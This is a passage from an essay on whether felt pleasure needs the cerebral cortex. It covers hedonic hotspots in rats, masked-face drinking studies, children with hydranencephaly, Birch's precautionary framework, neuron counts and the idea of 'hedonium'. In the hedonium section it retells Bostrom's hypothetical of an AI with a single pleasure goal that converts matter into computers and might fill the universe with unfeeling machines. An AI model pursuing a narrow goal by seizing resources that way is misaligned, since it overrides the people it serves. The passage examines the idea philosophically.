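Doctors put electrodes into people's brains only to treat illness, which limits who can be studied and which sites can be tested. Ultrasound may remove that limit. *Non-invasive neuroregulation techniques applied to patients with consciousness disorders* describes how low-intensity sound waves pass through the skull and meet at a spot a few millimetres wide, where they slightly deform the membranes of nerve cells and so change how the cells carry electrical signals. Ultrasound can reach deeper than magnetic pulses and weak currents applied to the scalp, which act mainly on the surface of the brain, so it is well suited to the purpose for which Freeman and Michel proposed it.

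The first results show that ultrasound can influence deep brain structures in healthy people. In *Targeting central thalamus with transcranial ultrasound reduces arousal in healthy volunteers*, Hopkins, Cain and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people before and after stimulation. Ultrasound aimed at the central thalamus made them slower and more prone to lapses on a task that requires steady attention. Ultrasound aimed at the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus, made them slower to respond to things on the opposite side and more likely to miss them. These effects are compatible with both views, because the thalamus might be supporting the cortex in each case.

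An older experiment shows how hard it is to confine the effect of ultrasound to a deep target. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation of cortical and thalamic somatosensory areas in human*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) aimed ultrasound at the cortex that registers touch and at the part of the thalamus that supplies it. Scalp electrodes recorded a response from both hemispheres in every volunteer, but only some volunteers felt anything in the hand. Stimulating this pathway can therefore produce activity in the cortex even when the person feels nothing. A feeling that followed deep stimulation would not by itself show that the feeling arose at the deep target.

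This complicates the result that Michel says would make him reconsider, which is that deep stimulation restores pain lost to cortical damage. Suitable patients would also be hard to find, since Roger, despite his extensive brain damage, feels more pain than most people. The nearest match may be people with pain asymbolia, who can tell a sharp touch from a dull one but do not find the sharp one unpleasant. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases since doctors first described the condition in 1928. The damage usually includes parts of the parietal cortex and the neighbouring insula, and the best-known group, six patients described in 1988, had only recently had their strokes.

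These patients still have the sensation of pain but no longer find it unpleasant, which is closer to what the subcortical view is about than the case Michel described. If ultrasound aimed at the PAG made a pinprick unpleasant for one of them again, the remaining cortex might have produced the feeling in response to a stronger signal. Researchers would therefore have to record from the cortex at the same time. Strong unpleasantness with little change in the cortex would be very difficult for Michel to explain. If the ultrasound had no effect, the result would be less informative, because the ultrasound might have failed to imitate the PAG's normal activity.

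The same experiment would work for pleasure. Some people get less pleasure from gentle stroking of the skin after a stroke, and they are probably much easier to find than people with asymbolia. Researchers could stroke their skin with and without ultrasound aimed at the PAG and ask how pleasant it felt, without telling them when the ultrasound was on.

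## Whether a pleasure reaction is a felt pleasure

An adult who has had a stroke can tell a researcher how pleasant a touch feels, but a rat or the laughing boy can't, so observers have to work from their reactions alone. Both sides can accept that decorticate rats play and that the boy laughs for his mother, but they disagree about whether such reactions are good evidence of feeling.

### "Liking" and "wanting"

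The neuroscientist Kent Berridge divides what people loosely call pleasure into parts. He writes "liking", in quotation marks, for the reaction to a pleasant thing and "wanting" for the motivation to get it. Used this way, neither word implies that the animal feels anything.

"Wanting" and "liking" usually go together, as when a hungry person reaches for cake and enjoys it. Berridge and Terry Robinson separated them in rats by destroying the nerve fibres that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia. Rats that had lost nearly all of this dopamine no longer ate on their own but still reacted normally to sugar placed in their mouths, so they had "liking" without "wanting". The reverse can happen in people with addictions, when the craving for a drug outlasts most of the pleasure it once gave.

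"Wanting" alone may drive a rat to press a lever, as it may have driven some of Heath's patients to keep pressing their buttons. This weakens Panksepp's argument that an animal's willingness to work for stimulation comes close to proving that it has a positive experience.

Reactions to taste are a more direct measure of "liking". In Grill and Norgren's test, researchers film a rat's face from below and count its movements frame by frame. A pleasant taste makes the rat stick out its tongue rhythmically, and a very pleasant one also makes it lick its paws. An unpleasant taste makes it gape, shake its head and rub its chin. Human infants and other primates share many of these expressions.

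### Small sites that strengthen the reaction

A hedonic hotspot is a small site in the brain where certain drugs make these pleasure reactions more frequent. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, describe the newest one, in a structure at the base of the forebrain that receives signals about smell. They implanted fine tubes on both sides of each rat's brain and injected a tiny amount of a drug that acts on opioid receptors, as morphine does. About 25 minutes later they gave the rat a weak sugar solution for one minute. The same rat received a drug-free injection on a different day for comparison.

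In 13 rats with tubes in the inner front part of the tubercle, the opioid raised the number of pleasure reactions to 173 percent of the comparison level. Two drugs that act on other receptors raised it to 183 and 198 percent. In 12 rats with tubes slightly further out, the opioid cut the number to 61 percent. To see how far the drug acted, Murata and Berridge stained other rats' brains for a protein that active nerve cells produce. The patch of raised activity had a radius of about a quarter of a millimetre.

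None of the drugs seemed to produce the reactions without sugar in the rat's mouth, so a hotspot acts more to amplify pleasure than to create it.

One of the earlier hotspots occupies the upper front quarter of the medial shell, a strip along the inner side of the nucleus accumbens. Opioid injections there can double or triple the reactions to sweet tastes, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation in the Nucleus Accumbens for Binge Eating Disorder*. Anandamide, a cannabis-like substance that the brain makes, has a smaller effect. In *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals*, it raised the reactions to 128 percent on average, but not when the researchers added a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Another hotspot is in the pons, in the parabrachial nucleus, which in Damasio's account also relays information about the body's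 condition.

The ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output, has a hotspot of about 0.8 cubic millimetres in its back half. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* recounts Kyle Smith and Berridge's finding that an opioid increased pleasure reactions when given there and reduced them when given in the front half. When cells in the pallidum die or a drug silences them, rats react to sugar with disgust. Thalamic rats have also lost the pallidum, and that loss may let the rest of their forebrain suppress the accepting movements.

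Cells in the pallidum also respond to a taste's current value to the animal. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, they normally fire vigorously for sugar but not for very salty water. After a drug makes a rat crave salt, they fire for the salty water much as they do for sugar.

In 2017 Daniel Castro and Berridge reported two hotspots in the rat's cortex, one in the orbitofrontal cortex and the other at the far back of the insula, where Craig placed the plain map of the body's condition. Murata and Berridge suggest that all the hotspots work as a network, because an injection in the tubercle also seemed to activate the ones in the pallidum and the orbitofrontal cortex. The evidence for this is thin, because they compared 22 regions and only a rise in a midbrain area rich in dopamine cells remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

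The cortical hotspots show that the cortex can strengthen the reaction, but decerebrate rats still lick their lips at sugar when their brainstems are cut off from every hotspot in the forebrain. This leaves open whether the cortex adds the feeling or only makes the reaction stronger.

Berridge, who did most to map the subcortical machinery of pleasure, and his frequent co-author Morten Kringelbach caution against treating the reaction as the feeling. They think "liking" can occur without awareness and that conscious pleasure may need further mechanisms. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, which draws on their work, distinguishes the conscious experience from the underlying reactions and suggests that the brain's coding of pleasure may peak in the orbitofrontal cortex. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch groups Berridge with LeDoux among those who think a conscious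 feeling arises only after further processing in the cortex.

### Drinking more without feeling better

Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, argued that even a healthy adult can "like" something without being aware of any reaction. Part of their evidence came from two drinking experiments they had run with Julia Wilbarger, reported in full in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005).

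In one experiment, 39 students rated their thirst and then judged whether faces with neutral expressions were male or female. Just before each face, another face flashed up for 16 milliseconds. The eight flashed faces were happy for some students, angry for others and neutral for the rest. When tested later, the students recognised the flashed faces no better than if they had guessed. After judging the faces, they rated their mood and received a pitcher of lemon-lime drink, in varying order. They could pour and drink as much as they liked.

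The table gives the results for a student well above average in thirst.

| | After angry faces | After neutral faces | After happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood, from −5 to 5 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |

The small differences in mood were not statistically significant and ran in the wrong direction. The faces had no reliable effect on students who were not thirsty.

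In the other experiment, 29 students each took a single sip. Thirsty students who rated the drink straight after the faces would pay 38 cents for a can if the faces were happy and 10 cents if they were angry. Thirsty students wanted to drink about another half cup after happy faces, but only another sip or two after angry ones. The students' answers to a questionnaire covering 20 feelings showed no difference between happy and angry faces that depended on thirst.

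These figures come from lines fitted to small samples, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The effect also disappeared when Winkielman and colleagues repeated the procedure later in the session with the opposite expression, perhaps because the students had become used to the faces.

In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words on Consumption-Related Behavior*, Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) found the same pattern in 50 more students, who drank more after happy faces than after angry ones without reporting a better mood. Some of them saw each face for a fifth of a second, long enough to notice it, and the effect was much the same. This is a problem for the claim that hiding the faces kept the students' feelings unconscious, because even visible faces did not change the mood ratings. Either the faces work without affecting mood, or the rating scales miss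 small changes. Winkielman and Gogolushko describe any conclusion about unconscious emotion from this procedure as tentative.

The 2005 effect was also closer to "wanting" than to "liking". The students drank more and offered more money, but they did not rate the drink as more delicious or sweeter. Winkielman and colleagues' own explanation is that the faces changed how strongly the drink attracted people. If that is right, the experiments show that "wanting" can change unnoticed, but they provide much less evidence about unfelt pleasure.

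The students may instead have felt slightly better without noticing. Birch points out that flashed faces are weak stimuli, and that a fair test would use people who are unusually good at detecting small changes in their own mood. People also have to decide how sure they must be before reporting a faint experience, and cautious people will leave some out. Winkielman and colleagues reply that a reaction strong enough to change drinking so much can hardly have been weak. But a weak reaction may be enough to make a thirsty person with a full pitcher drink much more.

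*Affective realism*, a note on a site named after the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, raises a different objection. On this view, the students felt the affect but were unaware of where it came from and what it made them do. That would fit the drinking but not the mood ratings, because the students only had to say how they felt, not why. The objection works only if the feeling was too faint to report.

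Birch describes other experiments that point in different directions. People with blindsight could sometimes say whether a face they had not seen was positive or negative, which suggests that they consciously felt a reaction to it. In another study, people told to use their feelings to judge a hidden face's expression did no better than others. LeDoux took this to show that no conscious feeling was involved, but only four of the 19 people tried to follow the instruction.

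The drink experiments therefore make unfelt affect plausible in people, at least as a mild push towards or away from something. They fall far short of showing that someone could laugh with delight and feel nothing. The participants also had a working cortex, which may have done the unconscious processing.

### From behaviour to feeling

The argument that the boy feels pleasure is usually left informal. Written out, it looks like this:

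1. In people who can tell us what they feel, felt pleasure normally causes behaviour such as laughing with someone they love.
2. The boy behaves in this way, in the circumstances where other people do.
3. Nothing else that we know of explains his behaviour as well.
4. So he probably feels pleasure.

The word "causes" matters in premise 1 because a behavior can be a good sign of a feeling that does not cause it. Birch's example is the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. In an ordinary adult, the reflex is a good sign of pain, but the pain does not cause it. If laughter is related to joy in the same way, the boy's laughter is a good sign of joy only if he also has whatever produces joy in the rest of us, which is the point in dispute.

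Premise 3 depends on whether people ever behave this way without pleasure. The answer differs among the four kinds of behaviour that supporters of the subcortical view cite most often.

Smiling and laughing are the easiest reactions to explain without pleasure. Patients in a vegetative state sometimes smile, although Birch warns against assuming that they feel nothing. He describes Kate Bainbridge, who was unresponsive for about five months after a brain inflammation and whose doctors presumed she was unconscious, but who later reported by keyboard that she had been in pain and terrified. Gelastic seizures are a better example, because the patients can talk about them. These seizures are brief epileptic attacks of laughter, usually caused by a benign growth on the hypothalamus. Some patients say they feel no amusement while they laugh. This shows that the full outward form of laughter can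 arise in or near the upper brainstem without felt pleasure. But the seizures occur regardless of what is happening, whereas the boy's laughter depends on who is with him.

There seems to be no comparable case for play. A tired parent may play with a child without enjoying it, but the parent has another motive, such as duty, which a young rat lacks. Sleepwalkers can do complicated things with little awareness, but these don't seem to include games in which each partner responds to the other. Play is therefore the hardest of the four to explain without feeling. But the lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it seems, because adults who have lost their cortex are usually in no state to play. Even if unfelt play were possible, we would have little chance of seeing it in people.

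People will sometimes work for a reward they do not notice. In 1991, R. J. Lamb and colleagues let men with a history of opioid addiction earn injections by pressing a lever many times. The men kept working for a dose of morphine so low that they reported no more effect from it than from a placebo, though they stopped when the injection contained no drug. The study shows that a person can register an outcome as worth repeating without reporting that they felt it. It does not show that rewards in people are typically unconscious, which is the evidence Panksepp asked for. Thalamic rats that work for a current in the hypothalamus might also be working for a reward they do not notice.

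People can also prefer someone familiar without knowing why. Antonio Damasio and Daniel Tranel studied a man with severe amnesia who could not learn to recognise anyone new. For several days, one member of staff treated him kindly and another unpleasantly. Afterwards he said he knew neither of them, but when asked to choose whom he would go to for a treat, he usually picked the kind one. The boy could likewise have told his mother from a stranger without consciously recognising her. But the man with amnesia may well have felt drawn to the kind person without knowing the reason, so his case does not show that the liking was unfelt.

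A defender of the cortical view can therefore cite human examples of most parts of the boy's behaviour, but not anyone who does all of it at once and reports feeling nothing. This makes felt pleasure a reasonable explanation of his behaviour, though not the only one, since several unconscious abilities might work together in his brain in a way they rarely do in an adult's.

### Piccinini's sleep test

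The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that overwhelming evidence shows children with hydranencephaly have what he calls creature consciousness. They sleep and wake, respond appropriately to some of what happens around them, and express emotions and preferences. In a blog post, *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex*, he asks whether they are also phenomenally conscious, meaning whether they have any experience. Since they cannot talk, he proposes looking at how they sleep.

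Healthy sleepers alternate between REM sleep, which brings rapid eye movements and most vivid dreams, and non-REM sleep. If the sleep of children with hydranencephaly has similar phases, Piccinini would count this as evidence that they have experiences. The mother of an eight-year-old girl with hydranencephaly wrote to him that her daughter's eyes often move noticeably while she sleeps. He thinks that if she is right, the burden of proof begins to shift to those who deny that the children have experiences.

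The test would probably provide only weak evidence. In a comment on the post, Nigel Pedersen pointed out that REM sleep is defined by brain waves and limp muscles as well as by eye movements, and that the children's brain waves are likely to be very abnormal. A more serious problem is that the pons generates REM sleep. In the 1960s the French physiologist Michel Jouvet found that cats still went through REM-like phases after he disconnected the pons from the brain above it. So the children would probably pass the test even if the cortical view were correct. Solms, who defends the subcortical view, has also reported that some people with forebrain damage stop dreaming but still have REM sleep.

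A grandmother who had helped raise a girl with hydranencephaly to the age of four wrote to Piccinini that she found his reply to Merker "educational and disappointing". He published her response as *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*. She wrote that her granddaughter had learned to say two words, to colour and to communicate, and had shown love. She took the children's responses to be absolute proof of voluntary control, and asked, "how can emotion exist without consciousness?"

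One reader replied that a brain might use information to guide voluntary action without any experience, so voluntary control would not prove experience. This is logically correct, but the same doubt would apply to the reader's own friends. The grandmother's question about emotion is close to Solms's question about unconscious feelings and has the same weakness, because an observer sees only the reaction. The girl's achievements are striking evidence of learning, but they exceed what most caregivers in the survey reported, so without a scan it is unclear how much cortex she had.

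### Acting without an answer

Birch thinks more evidence of the kinds now available is unlikely to settle the disagreement between LeDoux and Panksepp. To find out whether an experience has stopped, researchers need some sign from the person, such as a report, but one side or the other suspects that the brain processes producing the report are only consequences of the experience. Researchers cannot switch off the supposed source of experience, leave everything after it unchanged, and independently check whether the experience has stopped. Birch considers both positions reasonable but thinks it unreasonable to be certain of either.

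Birch therefore looks for something the experts can agree on, and suggests a range of positions that everyone should take seriously in practice. The table lists them from narrowest to widest, with what each would mean for the laughing boy. He uses "sentience" for the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

| What sentience requires | Where it could occur | The laughing boy |
|---|---|---|
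| Brain mechanisms found only in primates, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex | Primates | Feels nothing, unless enough of this cortex survives |
| The neocortex of mammals | Mammals | Feels nothing, unless enough cortex survives |
| The neocortex or something that does the same job | Mammals, birds and perhaps others | Feels nothing, unless enough cortex or an equivalent survives |
| Subcortical mechanisms centred on the midbrain | Vertebrates | Could feel pleasure in a simple form |
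| Those midbrain mechanisms or something that does the same job | Vertebrates and perhaps insects | Could feel pleasure in a simple form |

Birch leaves out theories on which experience requires language, since people who temporarily lose language can later describe what they experienced. At the other extreme, he excludes the idea that a spinal cord could feel by itself. He argues that we can decide how to treat someone without first settling which of the remaining theories is right.

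In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) recommends replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with the question of whether something is a "sentience candidate". A being is a candidate if the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if we know enough to identify what might harm it and to design precautions. Sentience need not be likely. By this standard, children with hydranencephaly would qualify, because most keep a working midbrain and their caregivers' reports give some idea of what distresses and comforts them.

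Birch proposes that when patients with disorders of consciousness show any sign of pain or distress, doctors should respond as they would to a conscious patient and give pain relief. He criticises the 1994 task force for stating without qualification that pain is experienced in the cortex. British guidelines from 2020 are closer to his view, since they advise staff to take grimacing and moaning as signs of discomfort until there is clear evidence to the contrary. Birch objects to that condition because nobody knows what such evidence would look like.

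How far precautions should go is partly a question of values, so Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens weigh the risk of suffering against the drawbacks of the precautions. He applies the same approach to neural organoids, which are clumps of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells. An organoid would count as a sentience candidate if it developed a working brainstem, including the midbrain, and had cycles of sleeping and waking. A similar rule would cover a lab-grown human body that kept its upper brainstem, regardless of what its makers called it.

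Birch wants this framework to be neutral between theories, but Farhan Lakhany objects that it cannot be. Birch allows that it is reasonable to believe that all living things are conscious, but his rules exclude plants and single cells because too little evidence supports that belief. Lakhany argues that insisting on scientific evidence is itself a theoretical commitment. This is a fair criticism of Birch's claim to neutrality, but it matters little for the children, because Birch already includes the brainstem theories in his range.

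Birch's advice is mostly about avoiding suffering, but he also wants clinical decisions to consider a patient's interest in well-being. For the laughing boy, that would mean treating his mother's company as something he may enjoy, and not sending him to live away from her on the assumption that he would not mind.

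## Whether felt pleasure needs less machinery than thought

Suppose the laughing boy does enjoy his mother's company. He would then have something that many people count among the best things in life, without most of the tissue that others use to talk, plan and remember. Cases like his suggest a general argument that pleasure is cheap:

1. The subcortex is enough for felt pleasure.
2. The subcortex is very small compared with the cortex, on which human thought depends.
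3. So felt pleasure needs much less machinery than human thought.
4. Much of the subcortex does jobs that have little to do with pleasure, such as keeping the lungs working.
5. So a structure built only for pleasure could be smaller and cheaper still.

Premise 1 is the subcortical view applied to pleasure. Premises 2 and 4 concern anatomy and are hard to dispute. The step to 5 requires the further assumption that an engineer could remove the other functions without losing the pleasure.

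Other cases besides the boy's also suggest that feeling doesn't require much intelligence. Sal-Sarria and colleagues mention adults with profound learning disabilities and people in the late stages of dementia, whose intelligence is very limited but whose emotional experience may be largely preserved. They contrast these people with smartphones, which they describe as intelligent but not conscious. However, people with dementia still have a good deal of cortex, so they support only the weaker claim that someone can feel without thinking much, not the claim that feeling needs little brain.

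### Hedonium

The argument's last step leads to hedonium, hypothetical computing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible from each unit of energy. The word comes from the researcher Carl Shulman's 2012 essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, according to the entry *Hedonium* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Shulman called the equivalent hardware for pain "dolorium" and expected, by symmetry, that the two would be equally efficient. His comparison is between pleasure and pain, so it would not show that either takes little energy compared with thinking.

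In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined an AI whose only final goal is pleasure. It makes hedonium by turning matter into efficient computers and using them to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. To save resources, it leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require. It might simulate only the reward circuitry, without memory, perception, language or executive function (planning and self-control). It might also simulate the circuitry coarsely, let many minds share parts of the same computation, or replace common calculations with a lookup table of stored answers.

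The AI Bostrom imagines takes only the shortcuts that preserve pleasure "according to its definition of pleasure". If that definition were wrong, the AI could fill the universe with computers that feel nothing. Bostrom argues only that an AI might simulate nothing but reward circuitry, not that such circuitry alone would feel pleasure.

The lookup table shows how a shortcut to a person's behaviour could leave out feeling. Muehlhauser (2017) investigated which beings might deserve moral concern in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He imagines replacing a person's brain with a table that lists a response to every possible input. The table would behave exactly as the person does, even talking about its feelings, but he claims it would have none. It would also be enormous. He quotes a calculation that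 a table covering only conversations of twenty ten-word remarks, in a vocabulary of 850 words, would need about 7.6 × 10^585 entries.

Bostrom's AI would use lookup tables only for small, repeated steps, where they save resources. Whether the pleasure survives then depends on which steps constitute it. In Muehlhauser's example, one part of a brain sends encrypted information to another, which calculates with it without ever decoding it. The person's behaviour stays the same, but the experience is lost if it depends on the second part receiving the information in its ordinary form. An engineer who judged hedonium by its outputs would not notice the loss.

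Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that engineered minds could get far more pleasure than people do from the same resources, assuming that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. Human pleasures, they argue, evolved to promote reproduction, so they are limited by hunger, libido, boredom and tolerance. Evolution may also have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from having any more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. An engineered mind would not need to have these limits or this imbalance.

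They also doubt that pleasure needs a brain the size of ours. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as people with perfect eyesight. This is a reasonable argument that high-resolution vision adds little to awareness, but it is weaker evidence about how much brain tissue awareness needs, because the visual cortex of people born blind is often used for other tasks.

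### Muehlhauser's review of the cortical view

Muehlhauser also found two kinds of argument that consciousness requires a cortex. First, people seem to be aware of processing in some parts of the cortex but not elsewhere. Second, disrupting certain cortical operations seems to abolish experience until those operations return. For example, patients in a vegetative state have much less activity than usual in the association areas, which combine information from different sources. When patients recover, some of the connections between the thalamus and the cortex recover too.

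Muehlhauser had time to examine only the evidence from vision. According to the leading theory, which is contested, visual processing splits into two streams after the primary visual cortex. One runs towards the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, where it recognises objects and people and typically leads to conscious sight. The other runs towards the parietal lobe, higher up, and guides movements such as reaching, without contributing to what the person sees. He quotes a comparison of the first stream to a human operator who picks out an interesting rock on Mars, and of the second to a robot that works out how to grasp it.

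Both streams run through the cortex, so if the theory is right, a process can take place in the cortex without being conscious. A defender of the cortical view then has to explain what the conscious areas have that the others lack. If only some of the cortex produces experience, even the cortical view allows felt pleasure with much less than a whole human brain.

Muehlhauser judged the case that consciousness requires a cortex to be "weak or at least equivocal". He thought it could become stronger if research on the other senses, emotion and memory supported the same conclusion, but he expected that evidence to be less developed and just as disputed. He also raised the possibility that people have experiences they cannot notice or report, in which case some of the processes that researchers call unconscious might be conscious. This is hard to rule out, but it applies equally to every process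 called unconscious, so it does not particularly support the idea that the brainstem can produce feeling.

He did not find the evidence from children with hydranencephaly conclusive either, partly because some cortex remained and their brains may have rewired. He also discusses Mike, a chicken that a Colorado farmer beheaded in September 1945. The axe spared most of the brainstem and one ear. Mike lived another eighteen months, fed with an eyedropper. He walked about, responded to other chickens, and tried to crow and to preen, though he no longer had a beak. One could cite Mike as a sign that a brainstem is enough for feeling, or as proof of how much a body can do without feeling.

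Muehlhauser concluded that there is not even a "moderately strong" case that a cortex is necessary. Premise 1 is the stronger claim that the subcortex is sufficient, so a reader could accept his whole review and still reject the premise. He calls himself a non-specialist whose reading was broad and shallow, and he last updated the review in January 2018. The review is useful mainly because he had no theory of his own to defend.

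One of his points supports the argument that felt pleasure needs less machinery than thought, even if premise 1 is false. Some researchers propose that consciousness first depended on the midbrain and shifted to the cortex as mammals evolved. If so, a fish might feel with its midbrain even though a person needs a cortex to feel. Someone who wanted to build pleasure with little machinery would need only one small brain that feels, which would not have to be part of a human brain.

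### Counting neurons

Published cell counts can be used to work out how small the subcortex is. Researchers break up preserved brain tissue in a detergent solution, which destroys the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, then estimate the total number of nuclei from samples of the liquid. *All brains are made of this* describes this method and the usual division of the brain into cortex, cerebellum and "rest of brain", which consists of the brainstem, thalamus, hypothalamus and striatum.

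*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) gives an average of 86 billion neurons for the human brain, with 16.3 billion in the cortex, 0.7 billion outside the cortex and cerebellum and, by subtraction, 69 billion in the cerebellum. An earlier count by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent found about 200 million neurons in the rat brain, with 31 million in the cortex and 139 million in the cerebellum.

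| Neurons, in millions | Cortex | Cerebellum | Rest of brain | Cortex plus rest, relative to rest alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 16,300 | 69,000 | 700 | 24 to 1 |
| African elephant | 5,590 | 250,710 | 740 | 9 to 1 |
| Rat | 31 | 139 | 30 | 2 to 1 |

The last column shows how many times smaller the machinery would be without the cortex, if neither thought nor feeling needs the cerebellum. For humans, this is (16.3 + 0.7) ÷ 0.7, or about 24.

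The ratio of 24 to 1 depends heavily on leaving out the cerebellum, which has four fifths of all human neurons. If thought needs the cerebellum and pleasure does not, the ratio rises to 86 billion ÷ 0.7 billion, or about 120 to 1. If both need it, the ratio is only 86 billion ÷ 69.7 billion, or about 1.2 to 1. Most neuroscientists would leave it out, because people with severe damage to the cerebellum, and a few who were born without one, can still say what they feel. But those people have a cortex, while the decorticate rats and most of the children with hydranencephaly have a cerebellum. The 24 to 1 ratio therefore combines evidence from different brains, and assumes that a brain missing both structures could still feel pleasure.

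The neuron counts are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that the 86 billion figure comes from four men's brains, so the true average could lie between about 73 and 99 billion. Another group used the same method on five women's brains, and its data suggest an average between 61 and 73 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the cortex alone are 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. With 0.7 billion neurons in the rest of the brain, these would give savings of between 16 to 1 and 31 to 1. An error in the 0.7 billion would matter more, because it is the divisor. The saving would be about 34 to 1 if the true figure were 0.5 billion, and about 19 to 1 if it were 0.9 billion.

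If premise 1 is right, felt pleasure needs at most 0.7 billion neurons, and probably fewer. That figure includes cells that control breathing, swallowing and eye movements, as well as the striatum, which some children with hydranencephaly may have lost. In the elephant, the 742 million neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum comprise 331 million in the striatum, 124 million in the pons, 109 million in the midbrain, 97 million in the thalamus and hypothalamus, and 81 million in the medulla. If human proportions are similar, the midbrain, thalamus and hypothalamus together have about 0.2 billion neurons, and the saving would be nearer 90 to 1. Much of the thalamus serves the cortex, so the region that Merker's theory concerns should be smaller still. If premise 1 is wrong, none of these numbers is an upper limit, because all of them would leave out something essential to pleasure.

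The table also shows that the ratio depends mostly on how much cortex a species has. Humans and elephants have about the same number of neurons below the cortex, yet their ratios are 24 to 1 and 9 to 1. The absolute number of neurons is more informative about how much machinery pleasure needs. If a decorticate rat enjoys playing, 30 million neurons are enough for some felt pleasure, about 1/570 of the 17 billion in a human brain without its cerebellum.

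Someone who holds the cortical view can reach a similar conclusion. Michel attributes experience to mammals, and an intact rat has only 61 million neurons outside its cerebellum, about 1/280 as many as a person. If intact rats feel pleasure, felt pleasure needs far less machinery than human thought, whether or not it needs a cortex. Excluding the cortex would only halve the rat's count. Michel cannot easily resist this conclusion, but LeDoux and Brown can, because they doubt that an animal can feel joy without awareness of itself.

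### A working animal or a pleasure module

The weakest part of the argument is the step from "the subcortex is enough" to "a structure built only for pleasure would be enough". In every case that premise 1 relies on, the surviving part of the brain was still running a living body. Decorticate rats explore, defend themselves and find partners. The boy's laughter depends on hearing his mother and remembering her voice, so it is at most evidence of felt pleasure in a creature that perceives and remembers. Bostrom's AI might lack both perception and memory.

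Hedonic hotspots seem only to amplify a rat's reactions to something it tastes, so their small size doesn't mean that they can generate pleasure on their own. Nobody has shown that a hotspot cut off from the rest of the brain produces anything like enjoyment.

The experiments that removed more of the brain also give little reason to expect that one could remove everything except the pleasure. Thalamic rats lost the accepting reactions to sugar that decerebrate rats kept, probably because removing one part of the brain can let another part suppress those reactions. An engineer who started with a brainstem and removed whatever seemed irrelevant might remove the feeling early on without knowing it.

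A defender of hedonium can reply that the body doesn't have to be real. A computer could send a simulated brainstem signals from an imaginary stomach and an imaginary playmate, and it could leave out the control of breathing. This is a good reply to the claim that pleasure needs a body of flesh, but the simulation would still need the machinery that handles the signals. On Merker's theory, that machinery includes a model of a body and a world, and a way to choose a target and an action.

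Merker argues that consciousness depends on how a nervous system is arranged, not on its size. He gives the example of a box jellyfish, whose nerve net has four partly independent pacemakers and lets it steer towards or away from things. He sees no reason to think the jellyfish feels anything, because it lacks the particular structures that support consciousness rather than because it is simple.

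This view partly supports and partly weakens the argument that pleasure needs less machinery than thought. If arrangement is all that matters, there may be no minimum size for a feeling system, and a well-designed one might need far fewer neurons than a rat has. But no amount of reward circuitry alone would produce pleasure, because the arrangement Merker describes joins needs to targets and actions. On this theory, hedonium would have to contain something like a small animal deciding what to do next.

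### Pleasure with nothing to want

Merker and Solms both explain feeling by the competition between needs. Bostrom's euphoric minds face no such competition, because they have nothing to choose or avoid and any needs they might have had are already satisfied. If valence exists to rank needs, a structure without competing needs may have no valence.

Solms's version of the theory creates a further difficulty for permanent euphoria. In his account, pleasure is falling uncertainty about whether a need will be met, so it should stop once the uncertainty is gone. A designer would have to keep creating new needs to relieve, and each would raise uncertainty, which is unpleasant. The designer could try repeating only the moment of relief, but it is unclear whether a system that has never been thirsty would experience the last second of thirst as relief.

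Explaining why feeling evolved does not settle what feeling requires now. Once evolution had produced a brain state that feels good, that state might feel good even in a structure with nothing to decide. Panksepp's theory would allow this more easily than Merker's or Solms's, since he treats joy in play as a product of the PLAY circuit itself. The objection to hedonium is therefore strong if Merker or Solms is right about what feeling is, but weaker if they are right only about its function.

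Taken literally, some theories of consciousness imply that feeling needs very little machinery. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories precise enough to program seem to allow extremely small implementations. Muehlhauser makes a similar complaint about the philosopher Michael Tye's theory. Roughly, Tye holds that a state is conscious if it represents something in a fine-grained way and is ready to influence belief and desire. Muehlhauser thinks this implies that some webcams and many ordinary programs are conscious, though he suspects Tye would disagree.

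Solms's equations have the same problem. The version with a single error could run on any phone, and it adjusts the weight ω exactly as the theory requires. So either a phone running it feels something, or feeling needs more than the equations describe. Solms can answer that the phone lacks competing needs that it could fail to meet, but a programmer could quickly add a few dozen.

One of Muehlhauser's test cases for his moral intuitions is a short program that only increases a variable called "my_pain". A similar program with a variable called "my_pleasure" would be the simplest hedonium imaginable, but hardly anyone would think that it felt good. Muehlhauser prefers to compare theories of consciousness as designs that someone could at least partly program, because such cases are then harder to hide. Until a theory can explain why a rat feels pleasure and this program does not, we won't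 know the smallest structure that could feel.

### The price of a unit of pleasure

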